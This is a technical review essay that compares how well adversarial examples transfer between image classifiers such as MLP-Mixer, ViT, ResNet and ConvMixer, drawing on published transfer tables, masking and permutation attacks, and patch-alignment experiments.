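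Direct attacks fool Mixer-B less often than ViT-B or ResNet-50, which is evidence against explaining the target gap by Mixer being easier to fool in general. With PGD at a budget of only 0.3/255, the corrected success rate is 57.5% on Mixer-B, 59.9% on ViT-B and 85.3% on ResNet-50. An earlier workshop version by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, described Mixer as being as vulnerable as convolutional networks at 0.1/255, but that impression comes mostly from clean errors. Correcting for them lowers the published rate from 29.5% to 18.2% for Mixer-B and from 35.8% to 31.0% for ResNet-50.

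Sensitivity to ordinary image damage is a more plausible explanation. On ImageNet-C, a set of test images degraded by blur, noise, snow and similar corruptions, ViT-B keeps 72% of its normal accuracy and Mixer-B keeps 61%. A perturbation of 16/255 made on another network also degrades the image, so it might lower Mixer's accuracy more than ViT's even where it exploits no weakness that Mixer shares with the source. But corruption sensitivity can't fully explain the table, because ResNet-50 keeps only 51% of its accuracy, yet Mixer-B's examples fool it no more often than they fool ViT-B.

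A benchmark by Li and colleagues provides a partial check on the role of training. It uses 5,000 images that all the tested networks classify correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. In one test, examples were made on ResNet-50 with a strong attack that combines momentum, random changes to the input and a gradient that favours the network's skip connections. They fooled Mixer-B on 61.3% of images and ViT-B on 51.7%. Mixer-B was also fooled more often than ViT-B in the 2021 table. But the benchmark also includes DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which share ViT-B's architecture but not its training, and the same examples fooled them on 52.4% and 63.2% of images. Training alone can therefore move a ViT's rate by 11 points, from below Mixer-B's to above it. The gap between the two targets in the 2021 table is only 7.6 points, under a weaker attack, so it is poor evidence about attention.

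Li and colleagues also found Mixer-B to be a weak source. With plain I-FGSM at 16/255, its examples fooled the nine other networks on 10.4% of images on average, compared with 17.8% for ViT-B's and 23.0% for ResNet-50's. Three of ViT-B's nine targets are other transformers, which raises its average, so this doesn't contradict the equal rates against ResNet-50. Mixer-B was also weaker than ViT-B on fifteen further targets, seven of them convolutional, where the strong input-changing attack, at 8/255 and without the skip-connection change, averaged 32.6% from Mixer-B and 57.9% from ViT-B. The averages cover all fifteen targets, so they don't show whether Mixer-B is weaker against the convolutional networks or only against the transformers.

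### The stripe experiment

Benz and colleagues also tried to explain why convolutional networks did worse under direct attack. They made a toy problem with two classes and one 224×224 image per class. Each image showed a black stripe on grey, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. They then trained a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and a small ViT on the two images. Each network had between 4.6 and 4.9 million weights.

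Their hypothesis concerned shift invariance. Write $S_\tau$ for the operation that shifts an image by $\tau$ pixels. Apart from effects at the borders, a convolution $F$ with stride 1 satisfies

$$F(S_\tau x) = S_\tau F(x)$$

because it applies the same kernel everywhere. If the network later averages over positions, the shift disappears, and a stripe receives about the same score wherever it stands. To make such a network see a horizontal stripe, an attacker can therefore put faint horizontal stripes anywhere in the image. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and has only ever seen a stripe in the centre, so the attack has to work there.

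The perturbations matched the hypothesis's prediction. The convolutional network's had stripes repeated across the image, the fully connected network's had one stripe in the middle, and the ViT's consisted of square patches. The convolutional network also needed the smallest change. Under the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, the perturbation's Euclidean length was 12.6 for the convolutional network, 25.1 for the fully connected one and 27.8 for the ViT. A second attack, DDN, gave 60.0 for the ViT, but the lower figure is the one to use because any such search gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation.

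The experiment provides little evidence about Mixer, because Benz and colleagues didn't include one and the fully connected network is a poor substitute. Mixer applies one embedding matrix to every patch, so shifting an image by exactly 16 pixels produces the same tokens in different rows of the table, except at the edge. Its token-mixing matrices then apply different weights to those rows. Mixer therefore has some of the convolutional network's weight sharing and some of the fully connected network's dependence on position, so either pattern of stripes is a reasonable guess.

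The experiment also did not measure transfer. The three toy networks were attacked only with their own gradients, on the two images they had been trained on, though a repeated pattern might well carry over to other convolutional networks. In the workshop version, Benz and colleagues said that shift invariance partly explains the lower robustness of convolutional networks. In the later paper they call the link "vague" and leave it to future work, which is fairer given that the result comes from two images.

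### Transformers as sources against MLP networks

More recent studies show that transfer to an MLP network depends heavily on the source. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed an attack called AFA, which searches for perturbations around which the source's loss stays high in every direction. The paper compared AFA with six other attacks at 16/255 and ten steps. Four of its sources are convolutional and two are transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table shows AFA and GI-MI, a momentum attack that was often the weakest in the comparison, and includes MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, for contrast. The rates are percentages, not corrected for clean errors.

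| Source | Attack | MobileNet-v2 | Mixer | ResMLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | GI-MI | 92.5 | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | GI-MI | 87.6 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Swin-T | GI-MI | 81.6 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50 | AFA | 98.2 | 62.3 | 68.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | AFA | 91.7 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| Swin-T | AFA | 94.7 | 93.2 | 97.6 |

The best result any attack achieved on Mixer from a convolutional source was 67.0%, from Inception-v4. Every attack from ViT-B/16 or Swin-T did better: the worst result was 89.1% from ViT-B/16 and 67.2% from Swin-T.

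These figures add to the 2021 table by showing that the order of the targets can reverse with the source. GI-MI fools MobileNet three times as often as it fools ResMLP when the source is ResNet-50, but it fools ResMLP more often when the source is ViT-B/16. A source that was only stronger overall would raise both rates without changing their order. Part of the reversal must come from ResNet-50 and MobileNet both being convolutional. But under GI-MI, ResMLP is hard to fool from the convolutional sources and easy to fool from ViT-B/16, which is good evidence that the ViT and the MLP networks share weaknesses.

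It is less clear what ViT-B/16 and the MLP networks share. It can't be attention, since the MLP networks have none. Swin-T also mixes tokens by attention, but with GI-MI its examples fool MobileNet more often than they fool either MLP network, as ResNet-50's do. Unlike ViT-B/16, Swin-T uses 4×4 patches, local windows and a grid that shrinks from stage to stage. The standard Mixer has the same 16×16 patches and constant grid as ViT-B/16, so the patches or the layout may matter more than the token mixer. With AFA the difference between the two transformers nearly disappears, so whatever ViT-B/16 has in common with Mixer helps a weak attack more than a strong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest only that transformers and convolutional networks extract information differently.

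Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 again fool Mixer more often than they fool ViT-B/16. GI-MI fools Mixer on 41.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 17.2%, while AFA fools them on 62.3% and 48.7%. The 2021 table and Li and colleagues' benchmark show the same order, though Mixer's higher clean error probably accounts for part of the gap in these results.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, had already reported high rates on MLP networks with an attack designed for transformers. Attention averages token vectors together, so the tokens in the later layers of a ViT grow more alike, and the attack exaggerates this. Let $z$ be the table of $n$ token vectors at some layer, $\bar z$ their mean and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The diversity of the layer is

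$$r(z) = \big\|\,z - \mathbf{1}\bar z^{\top}\big\|_F$$

which is zero when all tokens are identical. The attack chooses a perturbation that makes $r$ small in several middle layers at once. It needs no label, because the classifier's output doesn't enter the formula.

Gao and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 30 steps. One of their sources was ConViT-B, a transformer whose early attention layers can behave partly like convolutions. With this source, MI-FGSM fooled Mixer-B on 29.1% of images, and the new attack fooled it on 64.5%. PNA, an earlier attack on transformers, already reached 61.8%, so the new attack improved on the best existing method by less than three points, although they write that the rate on Mixer-B almost doubled compared with other methods. ResMLP-24 was easier to fool than Mixer-B, at 42.5% with MI-FGSM and 79.7% with the new attack.

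PNA's success may be the more informative result. It computes the source's gradient as if the attention weights were constants, so that the attack can't exploit the way they respond to the image. What remains is the path through the patch embedding, the skip connections and the channel-mixing MLPs, all of which Mixer has as well. If those common parts carry the shared weakness, PNA should help more against Mixer than against a ResNet. With ViT-L/16 as the source, it does:

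| Attack from ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| PNA | 52.4 | 36.7 |
| Feature diversity | 64.6 | 37.3 |

Under MI-FGSM, Mixer-B is no easier to attack than ResNet-50. Switching to PNA raises the attack success rate by 17 points on Mixer-B and by less than two on ResNet-50. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Gao and colleagues ran each older attack with its original settings, and PNA may differ from MI-FGSM in more than its treatment of attention. They attribute the high success rates on MLP networks to the feed-forward layers these networks share with transformers, but they didn't test this by changing those layers.

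### Universal perturbations

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that an attacker computes once and adds to every image, chosen so that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{ for most images } x,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Benz and colleagues made one perturbation on each of their networks, with ε = 10/255, and tested it on all the others. These are the published rates, in percent, for the same six networks as before.

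| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | Mixer-B | Mixer-L | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 93.9 | 32.7 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L | 42.1 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 43.3 | 30.6 |
| Mixer-L | 15.2 | 13.7 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 63.4 | 91.9 |

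The patterns from every source fool both Mixers on more than 95% of images, including ResNet-50's pattern, which raises ViT-B's error only three points above its clean level. When Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, they fooled Mixer-B on only 28.4% of images.

The two results are compatible. A universal pattern within 10/255 is also a permitted perturbation within 16/255, so an image-specific attack could in principle have used it. But I-FGSM follows the source's gradient for one image and does not optimize for a pattern that works on all of them. Still, no other target shows a comparable jump. Attacks from ResNet-50 fool ResNet-18 on 80.6% of images with I-FGSM and 63.4% with the universal pattern. From ViT-B to ResNet-50, the rates are 31.7% and 37.2%.

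If the result is real, Mixer's fixed token mixing is one possible cause. The patch embedding is linear, so adding $\delta$ to any image adds the same offset to its tokens. Apart from the rescaling in LayerNorm, Mixer then multiplies the tokens by the same mixing matrices for every image, so the offset should have a similar effect each time. In a ViT, the mixing weights depend on the image, so the effect could vary more. But ResNets also use fixed weights and don't share the problem. If fixed mixing were the cause, a pattern made on Mixer should also work much better than one made on a ResNet, but the gap is small (98.6% against 95.4%).

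Mixer-B still classifies over 70% of images correctly under larger, image-specific perturbations from ResNet-50, so perturbation size alone does not explain its failures under universal patterns. It is also more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, at 47% compared with 39%. The explanation would have to be specific to universal patterns and common to those from ViTs, Mixers and ResNets.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the preprocessing or evaluation, which the uniformity of the Mixer columns makes a serious one. Patterns from the six networks outside the Mixer family, counting the two omitted ResNets, all give Mixer-B an error between 95.3% and 95.7%, while their errors on ResNet-18 and ViT-B vary widely. If the test script fed Mixer badly scaled images, one would expect its results to depend this little on the perturbation. The fault would have to be confined to Mixer and to this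 one test, because the clean accuracies, the I-FGSM results and the other columns all look normal. It would also have to leave some information in the images, because Mixer-B still classifies more than 4% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Benz and colleagues say they have "no clear explanation" for the result. The workshop version reports the same image-specific transfer figures but no universal perturbations, so it can't be used to check the result. Later research on universal perturbations has focused on other targets. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tests patterns made on ViTs against convolutional networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) tests transfer among common convolutional networks, with an average of 70.1% from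 GoogLeNet. No one seems to have published a replication with Mixer.

The closest substitute for a direct test is Li and colleagues' benchmark of seven attacks that train a generator, a network that learns from many images how to produce perturbations for a given source model. With ResNet-152 as the source and a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled Mixer-B on 13.6% to 30.7% of images. All seven fooled Mixer-B more often than ViT-B, but none came near 95%. The test isn't direct because a generator adapts its output to each image and the budget is slightly smaller. The results still count against the idea that Mixer fails under almost any pattern learned from a large set of images.

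Two quick runs of the original test script would settle most of the matter. The first would use no perturbation. Mixer-B should then misclassify 13.8% of the images, and a much higher error would reveal a fault. The second would use a random pattern of ±10/255, and a high error there would mean that the universal attack had contributed little.

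## Masking the inputs of Mixer layers to improve transfer

In 2022, Lyu and colleagues reported their low transfer rates from Mixer as baselines for an attack that alters the source network. The attack sets random parts of Mixer's features to zero while computing the gradients, without changing the network's weights. When the attack uses momentum, masking makes adversarial examples from Mixer-B fool other networks two to three times as often. The masked and unmasked attacks use the same images, targets, budget and number of steps, so the mask must cause the gain. It is less clear what we can infer from the gain about Mixer's token mixing.

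### How the mask works

The attack is named after Maxwell's demon, the imaginary doorkeeper in physics who lets only some molecules through. Let $I_i$ be the table of tokens that enters layer $l_i$, which in Mixer-B has 196 rows and 768 columns. The attack multiplies it element by element by a mask $M_i$:

$$I_{i+1} = l_i(I_i \odot M_i),\qquad M_i = \begin{cases}\text{random matrix of zeros and ones} & \text{with probability } P\\ \text{all ones} & \text{with probability } 1-P\end{cases}$$

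Each entry of the random matrix is 1 with probability $p$. Lyu and colleagues use $P = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$, so a masked layer loses about 30,000 of its 150,528 input values, and a layer loses $P(1-p) = 14\%$ of them on average. The attack then takes the gradient through the masked network and updates the image as usual. The pseudocode doesn't specify when to draw new masks. Lyu and colleagues compare the method to dropout, a training technique that zeroes random activations so that a network can't rely on any one of them. This comparison implies that new masks are drawn at every step. If so, the perturbation has to work against many slightly different versions of Mixer.

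The two probabilities came from a short search on Mixer-B. With $p$ fixed at 0.8, transfer rates were highest at $P = 0.7$, and with $P$ then fixed at 0.7, they were highest at $p = 0.8$. In a separate test against DenseNet-201, a convolutional network, masking every layer at every step did worse than masking with probability 0.7. The search compared values by attack success on target models, which an attacker without access to those models couldn't measure.

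The values may also suit Mixer-B better than deeper networks. If each layer draws its mask independently, as the formula suggests, the skip connections carry a given value from the patch embedding to the classifier with probability $0.86^{12}$, or about 16%. In Mixer-L, which has 24 layers, the probability is 2.7%.

### Transfer rates with and without the mask

Lyu and colleagues attacked Mixer-B/16, Mixer-L/16 and Mixer-Glu, a variant with gated MLPs, using 50 steps at ε = 16/255 on their 1,000 filtered images. The table gives the rate in percent, first without the mask and then with it, for two of their four base attacks. "Diversity" is an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. SwinMLP-B is a Swin network with MLPs in place of attention.

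| Source, attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | ResMLP-36 | SwinMLP-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixer-B, momentum | 21.3 → 41.6 | 9.6 → 22.6 | 8.7 → 22.0 | 12.3 → 38.7 | 21.5 → 52.2 | 9.1 → 20.7 |
| Mixer-B, diversity | 8.9 → 31.4 | 6.1 → 18.0 | 7.1 → 16.7 | 7.7 → 22.5 | 26.1 → 57.8 | 12.7 → 25.2 |
| Mixer-L, momentum | 16.9 → 26.5 | 7.0 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 5.9 | 8.5 → 13.6 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
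| Mixer-L, diversity | 5.4 → 18.8 | 3.7 → 11.4 | 2.5 → 11.8 | 2.1 → 15.1 | 6.9 → 44.9 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Mixer-Glu, momentum | 32.6 → 33.1 | 15.3 → 19.3 | 15.5 → 22.9 | 23.8 → 39.0 | 46.9 → 71.6 | 12.9 → 20.0 |
| Mixer-Glu, diversity | 24.1 → 26.6 | 19.2 → 20.2 | 22.6 → 24.8 | 40.7 → 45.1 | 73.0 → 79.5 | 23.8 → 28.1 |

The largest gain is 38 points, when the mask is added to an input-diversity attack transferred from Mixer-L to ResMLP-36. The same pair gains only five points with a momentum attack, so the mask's benefit depends heavily on the attack it is added to.

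Three of the PGD baselines, which the table omits, look wrong. Lyu and colleagues also tested a translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel. Across three sources and eight targets, with and without the mask, its rates are within 1.5 points of PGD's in 45 of 48 comparisons. The exceptions are the unmasked rates from Mixer-B to ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and ResMLP-36, which are 9.6%, 7.6% and 18.5% with PGD but 2.8%, 2.3% and 9.2% with the translation-invariant attack. By the PGD figures, the mask barely helps against ViT-B/16 (from 9.6% to 11.1%) but multiplies the rate on VGG-16 by five. With the translation-invariant attack, it multiplies the rate by about four on ViT-B/16 and five on VGG-16, which is more consistent with the rest of the results.

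### Self-ensemble, token refinement and DenseNet-201

Lyu and colleagues also combined the mask with two methods designed for ViTs. Self-ensemble treats a network of $n$ layers as $n$ networks of different depths. It sends the output of every layer to the final classifier $f_c$ and averages the results before computing the loss:

$$F_k = f_c\big(l_k(\cdots\, l_1(I_1\odot M_1)\cdots)\big),\qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_k$$

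The final classifier was trained on features from the last layer, so it may classify features from early layers poorly. Token refinement instead trains a separate classifier for each layer and averages the $n$ losses.

Neither method alone improved transfer from Mixer much. Adding the mask raised the transfer rates by about 20 points on VGG-16, MobileNet-V2 and an adversarially trained EfficientNet. Mixer-B's examples then transferred to these three convolutional targets better than those made on DenseNet-201, even though DenseNet-201, unlike Mixer, is convolutional.

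Lyu and colleagues present this as a sign of the method's potential, but they seem to compare a heavily modified attack on Mixer with ordinary attacks on DenseNet-201. Modifying the attack can also improve transfer from convolutional sources. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) rearranged features inside a ResNet-50 during the attack and raised its transfer rate to the convolutional network VGG-19 from 43% to 70%. Showing that Mixer is the better source would require a comparison with a similarly modified attack on DenseNet-201.

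A journal version, *Maxwell’s Demon in MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports improvements of up to 55.9%. It also finds that the mask helps against four defended targets: three convolutional networks trained against attacks and one network that removes noise from its features.

### Overfitting or token mixing

Lyu and colleagues argue that the mask improves transfer for two reasons: it breaks Mixer's token mixing and channel mixing, so the network can't gather the main information in the image, and the mask also acts like dropout, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting the source model. Their experiments support the overfitting explanation much better than the one about mixing.

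The mask's position makes it impossible to separate its effects on token mixing and channel mixing. In the public code for Mixer, *timm/models/mlp_mixer.py* (Wightman, 2021), each layer is a metaformer block with a skip connection around each kind of mixing, and the mask applies to the input of the whole block. A zeroed value is therefore missing from the token mixing, the skip connection and, unless token mixing replaces it, the channel mixing. The published ablation varies only the probabilities. Masking only the input of the token-mixing MLP, with the skip connection intact, would test the token-mixing explanation directly, and the same mask on the channel-mixing MLP would be the natural control.

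The gains from masking are some evidence against token mixing having a special role in poor transfer. If unmasked perturbations transferred badly because they exploited quirks of MLP token mixing, they should already fool other MLP networks fairly well, and masking should help least on those networks. But with momentum, masking multiplies Mixer-B's transfer rate by 2.4 on both ResMLP-36 and ResNet-50, and by 1.9 to 3.1 across all eight targets. This evidence isn't decisive, because ResMLP mixes tokens with a single linear layer and may not share the quirks of Mixer's two-layer MLP.

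Wu and Luo found that a source model without MLP token mixing can gain in much the same way. They took a random share of the channels in one ResNet-50 layer and either swapped each value with one of its four neighbours or shuffled all the positions. They attacked 5,000 correctly classified images with 50 steps of I-FGSM at 8/255.

| Target | Unmodified ResNet-50 | Shuffled positions | Swapped neighbours |
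| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 43.3 | 56.8 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.7 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| ViT-B | 4.4 | 16.4 | 25.4 |
| Mixer-B | 8.8 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
| ResMLP | 7.9 | 19.2 | 31.4 |

Wu and Luo instead attribute the gain to long-range connections, which they think a convolutional network acquires when its features are moved around, making it behave more like a ViT or an MLP network. But swapping neighbours moves a value by only one position, and it did better than shuffling across the whole feature map. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the swaps affected about 30% of the channels on average and the shuffles 6%, in different layers. Still, the swaps added 27 points on VGG-19 and 29 on ResNet-152, neither of which has the long-range mixing that the explanation relies on. Wu and Luo also suggest that constantly changing the source works like attacking a group of networks.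 This would explain the gains on every target, and it would apply equally well to Mixer's mask.

If overfitting is the problem, stopping the attack earlier might solve part of it without a mask. Benz and colleagues' seven-step attack from Mixer-B did better against ResNet-50 (26.9%) than the masked attack with momentum (22.6%), though the tests differ in more than the number of steps. Lyu and colleagues compared the masked and unmasked attacks only at 50 steps, which may be a particularly bad setting for the unmasked attack. Running both at several step counts would show how much of the mask's gain remains when each attack uses its best step count.

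### Why Mixer-Glu transfers better without a mask

Without masking but with input diversity, adversarial examples from Mixer-Glu fool DeiT-B on 40.7% of images, compared with 7.7% for those from Mixer-B. On ResMLP-36, the rates are 73.0% and 26.1%. These large differences are puzzling because both sources are MLP networks with 16×16 patches. They show that the label "MLP-Mixer" is a poor guide to how well a source's adversarial examples transfer.

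Mixer-Glu replaces Mixer's MLPs with gated ones. In simplified form, with biases omitted, a gated MLP computes

$$\mathrm{GLU}(u) = W_3\big(W_1u \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_2u)\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity. Wightman's code uses this both for token mixing, where $u$ holds one channel's values at all positions, and for channel mixing. One half of the computation scales the other, so the strength of the mixing depends on the image more directly than in an ordinary MLP. That makes it a little more like attention, which could help it transfer to DeiT-B.

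However, the network differs from Mixer-B in several other ways. The timm library, from which Lyu and colleagues took their models, offers trained weights for only one network of this kind, gmixer_24. It has 24.7 million weights, and Wightman trained it on ImageNet-1K, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for gmixer_24_224.ra3_in1k*. The table compares it with the other two sources.

| | Mixer-B/16 | Mixer-L/16 | Mixer-Glu |
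| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Channels per token | 768 | 1,024 | 384 |
| Weights (millions) | About 60 | About 208 | 24.7 |
| MLPs | Ordinary | Ordinary | Gated |
| Trained by | Google | Google | Wightman |

Depth alone can't explain the advantage, because Mixer-L has as many layers as Mixer-Glu but is the weakest source of the three. Width and size remain possible explanations, since the wider and larger the network, the worse its adversarial examples transfer.

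Training is another possible explanation, but its details are unclear. The label on Google's Mixer-B weights in timm indicates pretraining on ImageNet-21K, while a comment in the same file describes them as ImageNet-1K weights. The library also has a second set of Mixer-B weights from another group, and Lyu and colleagues could have used either. timm's *HParams* lists Mixer-Glu's training label under recipes that use RandAugment and the RMSProp optimizer, but warns that the labels are only a rough guide. Wightman wrote on GitHub that the MLP networks used AdamW, and that the later settings for a related network are probably better than those for Mixer-Glu. Even so, Mixer-Glu reaches 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, according to timm's *Archived changes*, compared with the 76.5% that Benz and colleagues reported for Mixer-B. DeiT-B and the standard ResMLP-36 also learned from ImageNet-1K alone,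 so similar training might account for some of the transfer to them.

Without the mask, adversarial examples crafted with momentum on Mixer-B fool the eight targets 13.9% of the time on average, compared with 23.1% for Mixer-Glu. With the mask, the averages are 31.3% and 31.2%, and the gap on DeiT-B shrinks from 11.5 points to 0.3. With input diversity, the average gap falls from 20 points to 7. This suggests that perturbations overfit Mixer-B more than Mixer-Glu, and that much of Mixer-Glu's advantage disappears once the mask reduces the overfitting. Part of the convergence may come from tuning the mask on Mixer-B. On ResMLP-36, Mixer-Glu keeps a 19-point lead with momentum even with the mask, so it may share something with that network that the mask doesn't affect.

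MLP token mixing alone does not explain that lead. Mixer-Glu fools SwinMLP-B, which also mixes tokens with MLPs, less often than it fools DeiT-B, which uses attention. SwinMLP-B might just be hard to fool, but it also lacks the 16×16 patches and constant grid that Mixer-Glu, ResMLP-36 and DeiT-B share.

Measuring what the gating contributes would require training ordinary and gated Mixers with the same depth, width and recipe. No one seems to have published such a test, and recent work has mostly used MLP networks only as targets. Wu and Luo use ResNet-50 as the source to attack Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP, and Zhang and colleagues also use no MLP network as a source for AFA. The 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses four convolutional networks for attacks that combine several sources.

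## Does splitting the image into patches limit transfer?

Adversarial examples made on ordinary convolutional networks often fail against ViTs. Attention could explain this, but so could the ViT's first step, which cuts the image into separate square patches. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP also start with patches, and they seem to share weaknesses with ViT-B/16 although they have no attention. In 2022 Iijima and colleagues proposed that patch embedding causes the low transfer. If they are right, a convolutional network that begins with patches should resist examples from ordinary convolutional networks about as well as a ViT does.

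### How patches could shape a perturbation

Iijima and colleagues don't say why patches would have this effect, but the equations suggest a reason. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, $x_p$ a patch and $z_p$ its token, the gradient that an attacker follows is

$$z_p = E\,x_p + b,\qquad \nabla_{x_p} J = E^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_p} J$$

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, and the first layer does nothing to make those gradients similar. In ResNet-50, the first layer's 7×7 windows start two pixels apart, so each pixel lies in 9 to 16 windows and shares most of them with its neighbours. A perturbation made on a ViT could therefore change abruptly at the patch borders, while one made on ResNet-50 would not.

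In the stripe experiment, the toy ViT's perturbations had square patches that look like such tiles. Benz and colleagues thought splitting the image was the likely cause, but they didn't test whether the splitting affected transfer.

Splitting the image into patches could limit transfer in both directions, though the two arguments for this aren't very strong. A perturbation made on a ViT would be fitted to a grid that a ResNet doesn't have, and one made on a ResNet might rely on shapes that a ViT would split between tokens because they cross patch borders. But in ViT-B/16, the patch embedding $E$ turns the 768 colour values of a patch into 768 features, so it needn't discard any part of the perturbation, and attention can recombine the pieces from the first layer onward.

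### The ConvMixer experiment

ConvMixer is a good test case because it has a patch embedding and no attention. Iijima and colleagues compared it with a ViT and three ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, with images enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the rates are corrected for both networks' clean errors.

The attacks are the four parts of AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness. APGD-ce is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and APGD-t also aims for particular wrong labels. FAB-t searches for the smallest change that makes the source misclassify the image. Square tries random changes on the source without using gradients. A transferred example counts as a success if the target gives any wrong label. The table shows the success rates in percent.

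| Source | Target | APGD-ce | APGD-t | FAB-t | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 1.4 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-18 | VGG16 | 54.4 | 33.1 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-18 | ViT | 32.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18 | ConvMixer | 17.2 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| ConvMixer | ResNet-18 | 48.9 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| ConvMixer | ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| ConvMixer | VGG16 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
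| ConvMixer | ViT | 36.5 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

With ResNet-18 as the source, the results fit the hypothesis. All four attacks fool ConvMixer and the ViT less often than they fool ResNet-50 and VGG16, so a network can resist these examples without attention. FAB-t adds little evidence because its examples barely cross the source's decision boundary and hardly transfer to any network. ConvMixer resists better than the ViT under APGD-ce, but worse under the other three attacks.

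The results with ConvMixer as the source fit the patch explanation less well. If patches kept a network's perturbations from working on networks without them, ConvMixer's examples should do badly against the ResNets and better against the ViT. But its APGD-ce examples fool both ResNets on almost half of the images and the ViT on 36.5%, the lowest rate of the four targets. Iijima and colleagues write that ConvMixer's examples "could not mislead" the other networks, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 36% to 49%. Examples made on ResNet-18 also fool ConvMixer on only 17.2% of images, while ConvMixer's fool ResNet-18 on 48.9%. This looks more like ConvMixer being a hard target than like a mismatch between networks with and without patches.

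The ViT could be hard to fool from any source, which would hide a weakness it shares with ConvMixer. Comparing different sources on the same targets avoids this problem. When ConvMixer replaces ResNet-18 as the source, APGD-ce's rate falls from 54.4% to 40.9% on VGG16 but rises from 32.2% to 36.5% on the ViT. APGD-t's rate also falls on VGG16, from 33.1% to 27.2%, and rises on the ViT, from 5.5% to 10.6%. This is the experiment's best evidence for the hypothesis, though Iijima and colleagues don't discuss it. There are at least two other explanations. ResNet-18 and VGG16 may share weaknesses because both are ordinary convolutional networks, and ConvMixer and the ViT both keep a constant grid, which could matter more than splitting the image into patches.

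Other results show how well ConvMixer's adversarial examples transfer to other ConvMixers. As a possible defence, Iijima and colleagues trained ConvMixers on images whose pixels had been shuffled inside small blocks according to a secret key. If the blocks fit inside the patches and every block has the same shuffle, the patch embedding can undo it exactly by reordering the columns of $E$, so the trained network should be close to an ordinary ConvMixer trained a second time. APGD-ce examples from the original ConvMixer fooled these networks on 71% to 75% of images, about twice the rate on the ViT. ConvMixer's perturbations therefore transfer well when the whole design matches, but much less when only the patches and the constant grid are shared.

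These numbers are a weak basis for generalizing because they come from one ConvMixer, one ViT and one dataset, and the paper doesn't give ConvMixer's patch size. The ViT was pretrained, which may have made it harder to fool regardless of its stem. The images were also enlarged sevenfold on each side, so a 16×16 patch contains only about five of the original pixels and gives the embedding far less detail than an ImageNet patch would.

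### Attacks that line up with the grid

Better evidence that the grid itself matters comes from attacks that replace a small square of the image with arbitrary colours instead of changing every pixel slightly. Researchers call the square an adversarial patch, but "sticker" avoids confusion with the patches that the network cuts the image into. Stickers make it easy to vary only the alignment with the grid while keeping the network the same.

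Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, placed 16×16 stickers on images in two ways. An aligned sticker covered exactly one of the network's patches, while a misaligned one sat where four patches meet and covered a quarter of each. Aligned stickers raised the loss much more on DeiT-S, a small ViT. Alignment made no particular difference on ResNet-50, which has no patch grid, or on XCiT-S, a transformer with convolutions inside its blocks and a different form of attention.

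Although the aligned stickers produced a higher loss, they were no more successful. When Croce and Hein searched for the best position on each image, aligned and misaligned stickers both fooled DeiT-S on all 1,000 images. On XCiT-S the misaligned stickers did slightly better, leaving 4.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 6.7% for the aligned ones.

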